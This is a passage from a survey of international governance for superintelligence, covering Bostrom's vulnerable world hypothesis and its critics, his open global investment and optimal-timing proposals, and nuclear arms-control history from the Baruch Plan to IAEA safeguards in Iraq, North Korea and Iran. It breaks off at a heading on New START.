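Bostrom presents the vulnerable world hypothesis as one reason to favour global governance and mass surveillance. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He gives no overall verdict on either measure and leaves it to others to weigh this reason against the drawbacks.

Bostrom names several drawbacks of stronger surveillance and world government. Better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority suppress unpopular ways of life. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become timid and conventional. A world government would be remote from the people it governed and might grow sluggish or stop serving them. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, no rival states would remain to show that something else worked better, and political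 progress might end permanently.

That last possibility could itself be an existential catastrophe, since the term covers permanent worldwide tyranny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world has a 10% chance of existential catastrophe without strong global governance. If strong governance reduced this to 2% but added a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, the total would fall to about 7%. If it added a 10% chance instead, the total would rise to about 12%. Bostrom doesn't estimate either effect, and probably no one could do so with much confidence.

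The institution Bostrom has in mind would have to prevent wars between great powers, suppress arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate races to develop potential black balls, but it could leave most other matters to states. More controversially, he says that as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution in an emergency, even by means that weren't fully legitimate. He does not say he would welcome this. Most of the governments that would need to sign a treaty, however, would not be that superpower.

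One way to limit the danger is to build the monitoring system in advance and hold most of it in reserve. Bostrom admits that this creates "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that some later government could switch on. He suggests reducing the risk through structured transparency, in which several independent parties would have to approve the system's use and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. A treaty inspectorate could borrow this idea, for example by requiring inspectors from rival states to approve any release of data from a laboratory.

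In practice, Bostrom would start with partial measures in the areas where black balls seem most likely. His examples come mostly from biology. They include tracking key materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, better protecting whistleblowers, and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. These measures would cover only some dangers, perhaps only for a while. A treaty on AI alone would have the same limits, but like these measures, it could begin without a world government.

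### Missing data and accumulated fragility

Bostrom said little about the downsides of stronger governance because he considered them well known. In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that this was unfair, because anyone who searches for unfamiliar benefits of governance should search equally hard for unfamiliar costs. He also warned that "bad cases make bad law", since it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that would justify more governance against those that would justify less.

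Hanson also said he had seen no data series showing that small groups were becoming able to do ever more damage, whether with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, though many people in the technology world believed this. He quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon score about the same per dollar on an index of lethality. The heavier weapons also need large support teams.

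This counts against the claim that Type-1 vulnerabilities are already growing, although a black ball could arrive without any earlier trend. It is barely relevant to a race between states with enormous budgets. Hanson's point about unfamiliar drawbacks is more relevant to an AI treaty, because nobody has experience of an inspectorate that could stop research anywhere in the world.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, argues that civilization could collapse without drawing any black ball, as harmless technologies accumulate and come to depend on one another. An old family farm needed a blacksmith and some draft animals. A modern one may need satellites, specialized chips and remote servers, and the failure of any of them could spread. If a system needs all *N* of its components, and each fails independently with probability *F*, the chance that the system fails is

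1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂) … (1 − *F*ₙ)

With 100 components that each have a 1% chance of failure, the system fails 63% of the time.

Bostrom believed that strong policing and global governance together would stabilize most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue developing technology. If Manheim is right, banning dangerous inventions would not be enough, because the permitted ones would also add to the world's fragility. His hypothesis depends on several assumptions, including that engineers will keep favouring efficiency over resilience and won't foresee every failure. He notes that computer networks avoid this kind of fragility because their designers planned for it.

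The same arithmetic applies to a treaty. Suppose stopping a secret AI project requires an accurate declaration, a successful inspection, a correct analysis and a prompt response. If each works 90% of the time, all four work only 66% of the time. Negotiators can improve the odds by giving the inspectorate several independent ways to detect a violation, so that one false declaration doesn't defeat the system.

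### Seeing the danger earlier

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković disputes the urn metaphor's implication that nobody knows what is coming. He argues that inventions grow out of earlier inventions, so researchers could map the possibilities and identify black balls before they are drawn. He compares a good forecaster to a car mechanic, who doesn't know every part of the engine but knows how the main groups of parts fit together and which are likely to fail. Governments could then steer research away from danger and rely less on surveillance.

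A good map would help with Bostrom's timing problem, because diplomats could start work before the technology arrived. It would probably help less with superintelligence, because people have known for years roughly where that danger lies but disagree about how serious it is and whether their rivals will stop. A map might even speed up a race by showing each government the shortest route to the technology.

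Ćirković also worries that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father during the Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If monitoring slides into totalitarianism, it may create more people like her, and governments may respond with more monitoring. A novel is weak evidence for the size of this effect, though he also draws on scholars' descriptions of the nihilism and cynicism that totalitarian regimes produce. An AI treaty could largely avoid the problem by limiting inspections to laboratories and computing facilities, leaving private life alone.

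### Who acts for humanity?

A government that treats superintelligence as a national security issue may conclude that it must be the first to build it. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) warned that national security thinking could worsen threats to humanity, and proposed a security policy that protects humankind as a whole. This fits the argument for a treaty, because a state could then see its own restraint and a rival's as serving the same goal.

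Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that the change of perspective is so harmless. In security politics, a threat to survival justifies exceptional measures, and whoever defines the threat gains power. Humanity has no government, so particular states and experts would speak for it. They fear that a "global security elite" would pursue its own interests in humanity's name. They distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Emergency powers against a threat can end when the threat does, but powers against a risk might never end, because some risk always remains.

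The critics cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic example and say that it leads to pervasive planetary surveillance. Ćirković considers this a misunderstanding, because Bostrom proposes such measures only in proportion to the danger. Ćirković is right that Bostrom gives no general endorsement. But the critics' reading has some basis in the paper, since Bostrom writes in the summary that a general capacity to survive Type-1 inventions would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

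Their concern about power applies in either case. Bostrom would accept, at least for the purposes of his argument, a solution imposed by one superpower. If the United States or China forbade everyone else to build superintelligence but kept its own programme, that country could describe this as protecting humanity. A treaty could guard against that by applying the same limits and inspections to its most powerful members, though those members would have to agree to it.

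### Does effective governance solve the problem?

Bostrom defines strong global governance as the capacity to make states cooperate reliably on vital security matters, even when they have strong incentives to cheat or not to sign. Almost by definition, a world with that capacity could stop a race to superintelligence. But a government that won't suspend its AI programme for fear of its rivals is unlikely to give a global institution the power to shut the programme down, because it would be giving up control of AI and much else.

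His advice to build such an institution early is also hard to follow. Governments have little reason to surrender so much power before a danger is visible, and once it is visible there may not be enough time to build the institution.

The argument is still useful as a test of proposed treaties. An agreement that binds only its members, and lets them leave with six months' notice, does not provide what Bostrom considers necessary. But the test may be too strict for any single technology. He treats anarchy as a matter of degree, and the Montreal Protocol worked without a world government. If only two or three states could build a superintelligence and all of them feared it, mutual inspection might be enough. If a dozen states could build one and some were unconvinced of the danger, somebody would have to force those states to comply, and Bostrom does not explain how states would create that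 power.

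## Bostrom's alternatives to a ban: conditional stabilization and open investment

Some of Bostrom's proposals could begin without a global authority. In a paper with two colleagues, he suggested that governments should be able to stop a catastrophic race to superintelligence but do so only if necessary. He later proposed letting companies build AGI while people and governments around the world, including rivals, buy shares in those companies. Neither proposal would ban superintelligence. In 2026 he argued that, for people now alive, waiting decades for safer AI could be worse than accepting a considerable risk of extinction.

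### Goals for governments that disagree

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016, revised 2018) looked for policy goals that people with very different politics could accept. They asked how the approach of superintelligence should change a government's existing priorities, rather than defending one ethical theory. If a government now gives a goal emphasis *X*, it should change that emphasis to *f*(*X*), where *f* depends on the special circumstances that superintelligence would create. They call this a vector field approach because it gives a direction of change from every political starting point.

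For example, if a poor state gives 0.1% of its income in foreign aid, hardly anyone benefits. But if superintelligence made a state so rich that 0.1% could give everybody in the world an excellent life, it would be crucial that the state gave 0.1% and not zero. Even a government that cared only slightly about foreigners should want to guarantee that minimum. The method works only where the new circumstances move most starting positions in the same direction.

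The results are desiderata, or qualities that a good policy should have. These matter most for a treaty:

- **Expeditious progress.** Safe superintelligence very probably arrives in the end, and useful products arrive soon.
- **Conditional stabilization.** If a failure to coordinate would otherwise end in catastrophe, somebody takes the necessary drastic measures in time.
- **Universal benefit.** Everyone exposed to the risk gets some share of the gains.
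- **Continuity.** Wealth and power don't become needlessly concentrated or change hands chaotically.
- **Speed and decisiveness.** Governments can make and carry out global decisions quickly, or else slow AI down until their usual procedures can cope.

Universal benefit is more definite than the common good principle of 2014 because it rests on compensation for risk. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. A superintelligence project would endanger her too, and nobody could compensate her after a fatal disaster, so fairness requires that she share in the gains if the project succeeds. A treaty that reserved the gains for its members would not meet this requirement.

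### A brake for emergencies

Bostrom and colleagues mention three possible means of stabilization: establishing a singleton, monitoring the whole world intensively, or strictly suppressing dangerous technology and knowledge. Like the reserve monitoring system in Bostrom's 2019 paper, any of these would have to exist before anyone needed it.

A treaty could copy the idea. For instance, its members might go on developing AI but agree to halt for a year if inspectors found that two leading developers had dropped safety tests to keep up with each other. Members would give up little at first, which should make the treaty easier to sign. But the halt would begin when the race was closest, which is when each member would have the most reason to dispute the finding or leave.

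The goals also conflict. Superintelligence might soon free people from aging, so anyone who hopes to live until then has a reason to oppose a halt in development. But slower progress would give governments more time to prepare the means to impose one.

Ordinary treaties are too slow to keep up with AI, and slowing AI down until diplomacy can catch up would delay its benefits.

Stabilization may conflict with continuity as well. They raise the option of favouring a path that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world in an emergency, but also to take everything. They point out that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

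Bostrom and colleagues leave concrete policies to further research. Their list is useful to a government judging a draft treaty, but it doesn't show how many years of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

### Shares in AGI

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a more concrete model that is close to the present situation. Companies would develop AGI under rules set by their home governments. Investors worldwide could buy shares, the companies would have stronger internal oversight than usual, and governments would make expropriation (the seizure of private property by a state) as difficult as possible. States would add international agreements as far as these proved desirable and feasible.

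Bostrom's main example is an imaginary American company called AGI Corp. Foreign governments and citizens may buy its shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Shares carry one, 10 or 1,000 votes, and the company could restrict those with more votes to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. The American government can still forbid unsafe products, or stop development until the company meets safety standards, but it promises not to nationalize the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell.

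Bostrom gives the voting numbers only as an illustration, but under them a shareholder's voting power could differ greatly from its stake. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, that 1% would have 91% of the votes. A foreign government that owned 20% of the company in one-vote shares would have less than 2% of the votes.

The company could put some of its data centers abroad to make the American promises more credible. Bostrom also suggests giving cryptographic keys to several countries and building data centers that run only while enough of those countries send signed messages. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six could shut the data centers down by withholding their messages, but no country could do so alone. He proposes this to protect investors, but the same mechanism could enforce a safety agreement if the countries holding the keys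 had one.

The model allows for one leading company or several, and Bostrom doesn't choose between them. Several companies would compete for customers, but they would also race one another. The host government could create a single leader by denying licences to the others or forcing them to merge.

### Manhattan, CERN and Intelsat

Bostrom compares his model with three others. The first is based on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The second is based on CERN, the European physics laboratory that several governments run together. The third is based on Intelsat, an intergovernmental organization that built a worldwide satellite network and gave members votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The table summarizes his judgements.

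| | Open global investment | Manhattan Project | CERN | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Private and public investors worldwide | One government | Member governments | Member governments |
| Who pays | Mostly investors | Taxpayers, massively | Taxpayers, massively | Member governments, which may struggle to afford it |
| Setting it up | Quick, since it uses existing company law | Possibly slow and difficult | Slow, and needs a treaty | Slow, and needs a treaty |
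| Appeal to present AI companies | Strongest | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Who gains | Shareholders, and the public through taxes | Mainly one country | Potentially the widest group | Member states |
| Stops rival projects by itself | No | No | No | No |

On fairness, Bostrom points out that an American government project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership. He also compares Gini coefficients, which run from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. The American project's coefficient would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake. The coefficient for world share ownership is probably between 0.90 and 0.92, so open investment would be somewhat less unequal, though still very unequal.

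A CERN for AGI would face the same risk of leaks as the joint project in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom acknowledges that it might suit the great powers better than an American company. Other governments might also prefer an Intelsat, because it would seem more legitimate and its profits would not go first to the American tax authorities.

The last row of the table matters most for existential risk. The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by building Intersputnik with other socialist countries. A CERN for AGI could become the world's only project if every capable state agreed to give up its own, but that agreement would be the kind of treaty these models were supposed to make unnecessary. Bostrom doubts that the political will for it exists.

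### What a stake does to the incentive to race

An invented example shows how shares might help. A company in one country is building AGI that will be worth 100 to its owners if it works and nothing if it causes a disaster. If a rival state stays out, the company takes care and has a 90% chance of success. If the state races, both sides cut corners and the winner's AGI has only a 60% chance of working. The state keeps its shares in the company either way, but they are worthless if its own project wins.

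| The rival's position | Expected gain if it stays out | Expected gain if it races |
|---|---|---|
| No shares, 50% chance of winning | 0 | 30 |
| 20% stake, 50% chance of winning | 18 | 36 |
| 20% stake, 10% chance of winning | 18 | 16.8 |
| The same, with a 20% risk that the host confiscates the shares | 14.4 | 14.6 |

The stake reduces the strong rival's advantage in racing from 30 to 18, so it still races. It would need to own half the company for staying out to be as good as racing. The weak rival stays out until it doubts that it will keep its shares, which explains why Bostrom puts so much effort into preventing expropriation.

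Shares give a rival state part of the gains from AI, which should lower what the 2013 race model called enmity. They do much less for its security. The host government might refuse to sell the most powerful AI abroad, and dividends wouldn't protect the rival from an army that used it. Bostrom concedes that China, for example, might run its own project even if it had invested heavily in American companies and trusted the American promises. A state without shares has even less reason to hold back. Bostrom still thinks shares might make rival projects less urgent or smaller, and that a rival might step back entirely if racing became overwhelmingly dangerous.

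Owning shares also doesn't let a rival verify that the company's system is safe. The host government would do most of the checking. As for the four questions that apply to any agreement, the basic model includes no international limit on AI, no foreign inspectors and no timetable for discovering violations. Its remedies, such as lawsuits and the seizure of data centers, mainly protect investors. Separate agreements would have to fill these gaps.

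### Property rights against treaties

In an August 2025 version, Bostrom added an argument that foreigners can rely more on American property law than on American treaties. In 1943 and 1944, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed in writing to cooperate fully on atomic energy, including after the war. Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides even a treaty that the Senate has ratified. But the Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property, including foreigners' property.

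This is a serious warning for anyone drafting an AI treaty, but it doesn't make shares a substitute for one. Bostrom notes that the United States has sometimes frozen or seized foreign assets during national security crises, and a close race to superintelligence would probably be such a crisis. Compensation can also come late. The American military seized the Black Hills from the Sioux in 1876–77 in violation of a treaty, and the Supreme Court awarded them money in 1980. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land, and a state that feared for its survival would care even less about money.

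### Objections and replies

Readers of the forum LessWrong raised several objections. One reader, who had declined to invest early in the AI company Anthropic because of existential risk, complained that the model would legitimize huge profits for people who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom answered that there should be a presumption against confiscating what people had earned under the existing rules. Governments could still tax it, he said, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate on gains above a trillion dollars.

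Another commenter warned that investors in an AI company lose money if they campaign for strict regulation, and that the company may put pressure on them. The warning was about individuals, but it could also apply to governments, since a state that owned 20% of AGI Corp would have a financial reason not to demand a halt.

When someone asked what would happen if an AGI tried to take over the world, Bostrom replied that the open investment model doesn't particularly address this, and that every other model has the same problem. He saw some advantage in a double veto, since either the company or the host government could stop a dangerous system, while a government project would have only one veto. Foreign governments would have no veto, and the company and the host government would both profit from going ahead, the company through sales and the government through taxes.

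The sharpest exchange was with a commenter who wanted to shut down frontier AI development. Bostrom agreed that open investment would be the wrong model for anyone who thought AGI should be stopped completely. He said the paper "doesn't address the desirability of developing AGI", and added that he thought AI was more likely to be aligned with human interests than to be shut down. The commenter disagreed, arguing that workable plans for global governance exist but nobody has shown that alignment can be solved.

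Bostrom's comparison does little to show whether a shutdown would be desirable. Someone could put the chance of alignment at 30% and the chance of a shutdown at 10%, and still conclude that a shutdown was worth fighting for. He also said that he is not strongly committed to open investment and could easily come to favour something else.

### How long to wait

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took up the question he had left open. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die without a medical breakthrough. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies an average of 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching raises life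 expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

Waiting is better than launching at once if safety research is reducing the risk fast enough. From the formula in Bostrom's appendix, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is about 19%. The wait is then a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, and eight months if it starts at 20%.

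When the risk of dying from the launch is 19%, another year of research lowers it by about two percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so their deaths lower the average chance of survival by about the same amount.

Few supporters of a treaty would accept a 19% chance of extinction. That risk is acceptable under the model because it counts only people alive now. Much of the case for preventing existential risk concerns future generations, which Bostrom leaves for later work. In a note, he cites his 2003 finding that even very long delays can, in theory, be best if they reduce existential risk and future people count.

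The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. A commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that counting life-years leaves out other things people want, such as for the world not to end, and expected others to quote the paper in support of more than it claims. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarized the paper in the newsletter *Import AI 445* under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

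Bostrom had written that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he appears to have added that he would not argue that counting only existing people is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. In another reply to critics, apparently also his, he defends the approach as concerned with more people than ordinary politics is, because governments care little even about living people in other countries. That may be true of governments, but it doesn't show that the approach is right.

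His views on delay have changed less than one would infer from the 97% figure. In 2017 he already wanted the leading developer to be able to pause once it had a finished system, and in 2019 he called permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe. His paper with Dafoe and Flynn also expressed a wish for fast progress. But his emphasis has shifted. *Superintelligence* ended by calling the reduction of existential risk humanity's principal moral priority, at least from an impersonal perspective. The 2026 paper sets that perspective aside and sums up its practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

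### Which kind of pause?

Bostrom advises moving quickly until AGI is possible and then, if necessary, pausing before full deployment. He expects safety research to advance fastest at that stage, because researchers can test the real system and use it to help them. In many versions of his model, the best pause lasts a few months to a few years. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving while developers waited, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended.

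A leading developer could pause alone by using up its lead. Bostrom likes this option because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimated the current lead, whoever holds it, at a few months. A longer pause would require the competitors to stop too.

A government moratorium could last longer, but it might exempt military work, which would move AI development into secret programmes. An international prohibition with effective verification might avoid that danger, but Bostrom fears that it would become permanent, since AI development could not continue anywhere else, and that the system enforcing it might lead to global totalitarianism. If enforcement were weak, development would continue in the least cooperative states or in secret.

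Bostrom is more open to a limited agreement. If American and Chinese projects were roughly level and about to produce dangerous systems, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to verify that their biggest AI centers were idle. This comes closer to a treaty obligation than anything in his open investment proposal, because it limits a particular activity and outsiders can check it on site.

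Bostrom doesn't say how soon the inspectors would discover a training run somewhere else, or what the other side would do about it. In a race that close, a few weeks of secret training might be decisive. The two governments would also have to recruit inspectors and agree on their rights of access well beforehand, while both were still moving as fast as they could towards AGI.

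## Nuclear weapons: from the Baruch Plan to New START

Since 1946, governments have tried to control nuclear weapons through very different kinds of agreement. The Baruch Plan would have put every dangerous nuclear activity under international ownership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, leaves nuclear industries under national control but subjects most of them to inspection. New START, which lasted from 2011 to 2026, let the United States and Russia keep large arsenals but capped their size.

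The highly enriched uranium for a bomb comes from enrichment plants, and the plutonium from reprocessing plants. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share, usually to less than 5% for power stations and to about 90% for bombs. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors create it inside their fuel and reprocessing plants can separate it. Both kinds of plant have civilian as well as military uses, and a complete ban on enrichment would leave most of the world's nuclear power stations without fuel.

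### International ownership

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would take control of the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that produced bomb material in dangerous quantities, and license safer work such as research reactors.

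Much of this came from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American study from earlier that year. Its sponsors thought that merely committing to outlaw atomic weapons offered little hope of security, according to Famous Trials' text of *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. They wanted the agency to take over only the dangerous activities and leave other research as free as possible.

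Baruch expected ownership by the Authority to make inspection easier. Only the Authority could run enrichment plants, so any other plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out whether it was making reactor fuel or bomb material. Baruch called such a plant an "unambiguous danger signal". He also wanted the Authority to have the sole right to study atomic explosives, because inspectors who knew less than the cheats might not recognize what they were looking at.

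Baruch estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. But the Authority's plants would be in many countries, and a government that seized one might have a bomb within 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted states to agree on penalties in advance and carry them out almost at once, without any great power being able to use its veto in the UN Security Council to protect itself or an ally.

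The Baruch Plan is probably the closest any government has come to proposing the kind of global institution that Bostrom described in 2019. Baruch did not say who would punish a great power that seized a nuclear plant, or how to do so without starting a war.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, soon made a counterproposal. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require the destruction of existing stocks. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed before controls were set up, while the United States wanted the reverse.

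Gromyko rejected the American plan on July 24. According to nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), the Authority would have decided by majority vote outside the Security Council, and the United States could count on the majority. The Soviet Union would have given up its veto and handed much of its nuclear industry to a body that its main rival could dominate.

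The order of events also favoured the Americans. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had to open its uranium deposits to foreign surveyors while the United States kept its monopoly on the bomb. Even after disarming, the United States would have kept its knowledge of how to build one, which the Soviet Union lacked. The Soviet proposal to disarm first looked just as dangerous to Washington, since the United States would have given up its bombs in return for a promise.

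Better voting rules might not have saved the plan. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the negotiations carefully but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. If Stalin had already decided that he needed one, the arms race was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than a trust dilemma, and inspections alone could not have stopped it.

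### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT recognises five states that had nuclear weapons before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, these members may use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

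Treaty members without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all their nuclear material and checks their accounts of it. The five members with nuclear weapons accept safeguards only at selected facilities and may withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and the IAEA inspects only particular items there.

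John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is partly responsible, but it is hard to say how much it contributed, because many of the states that did not build nuclear weapons also had American protection or little use for them. The treaty has been much less successful in bringing about the disarmament it promised.

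### Counting plutonium and uranium

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors examine its records, measure samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. To plan inspections, they need to know how much missing material would matter and how quickly they would have to detect the loss.

The IAEA safeguards glossary defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). At 60% enrichment, for example, about 42 kg of uranium contains that much uranium-235 (25 / 0.6 ≈ 42).

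The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn stolen material into the metal parts of a bomb, assuming it had already built and tested everything else.

| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days |
| The same materials in pure compounds, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
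| Uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA uses these times to decide how quickly it needs to detect a theft and how often inspectors should visit. An inspector who checked a store of plutonium metal once a month might arrive three weeks after the state had finished the weapon parts. Cameras and seals help only if someone checks them soon enough. It is therefore very hard, with the most dangerous materials, to detect a breakout and respond before it is complete.

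A state might take small amounts of nuclear material over a year. This is hard to detect in plants that handle powders and liquids, because some material sticks in the pipes and no measurement is exact. If a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. The glossary lists other tricks, such as replacing fuel with dummies or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone.

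Critics think the thresholds are too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* refers to a proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. One kilogram of plutonium would then be a significant quantity, and the uncertainty at the plant in the example could hide eight significant quantities.

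### Iraq and the undeclared sites

Inspectors could audit the nuclear material a state declared, but they had little means of checking that the declaration was complete. Iraq was a party to the NPT, and inspectors had repeatedly found its declared material in order. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting for years.

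The IAEA began reforms in 1993 that led to the Model Additional Protocol, adopted in 1997. A state that accepts the protocol must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including mines and exports of specialized equipment, and must give inspectors wider access, often at short notice. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which may show that uranium has been enriched there. The IAEA draws its broadest conclusion, that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use, only for states that have both a full safeguards agreement and the protocol in force.

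The protocol is voluntary, so a state with something to hide can decline it. It also exempts theoretical and basic research from the reporting rules. This exemption matters little for nuclear weapons, since a state that understands the physics still has to obtain the nuclear material.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not allow inspections until 1992. Within months, the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. A deal with the United States in 1994 froze its plutonium production for about eight years, in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty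 in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Inspectors found the first discrepancy fourteen years before North Korea's first test, so other governments had plenty of warning. But North Korea could endure every response they were willing to use. Sanctions didn't persuade it to stop, and an attack could have led it to shell Seoul, which is within range of its artillery.

North Korea expelled the last inspectors in 2009, and the IAEA has since had to monitor its programme from a distance. Other governments still refuse to accept North Korea as a nuclear-armed state. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026) condemned the country at the IAEA's board meeting in September 2026. The European Union's undated *EU Statement* to the UN General Assembly insisted that North Korea could never have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, which denies it legal recognition but does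 not remove its weapons.

### Iran

Iran shows what can happen when other states do use force. A 2015 agreement limited its uranium enrichment to 3.67%, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later went far beyond the limit. By June 13, 2025, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to IAEA estimates in Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). At 60%, that much uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

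*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes how inspections in Iran stopped in 2025. On June 12, the IAEA's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement by failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on June 22. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and soon withdrew its staff. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation, although the IAEA maintained that no circumstances could justify suspending safeguards. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in September, but Iran cancelled them in November.

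Diplomatic penalties also followed. The US government's *U.S. Statement* (2025) to the IAEA's board said earlier Security Council resolutions against Iran were back in effect. A second war began in February 2026 and brought further strikes on nuclear sites. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

None of this had restored inspections by November 2026. The IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). An Iranian deputy foreign minister said in a television interview that inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended permanently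 and Iran's conditions had been met (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*).

The uranium may still lie under the rubble. Inspectors can't verify that, but this isn't evidence that Iran has diverted it, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding the damaged facilities. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so they may well have delayed an Iranian bomb. But they also left inspectors unable to verify a stock of uranium large enough for about ten bombs. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, and inspectors were due there on the day Israel attacked. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where that plant is.

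Grossi told the board in June 2026 that the conflict had harmed the whole safeguards system (IAEA, 2026). Other governments may conclude that declaring a site makes it a target for an enemy. An AI treaty enforced by threats to bomb forbidden data centers would give states the same reason to hide them.

### New START

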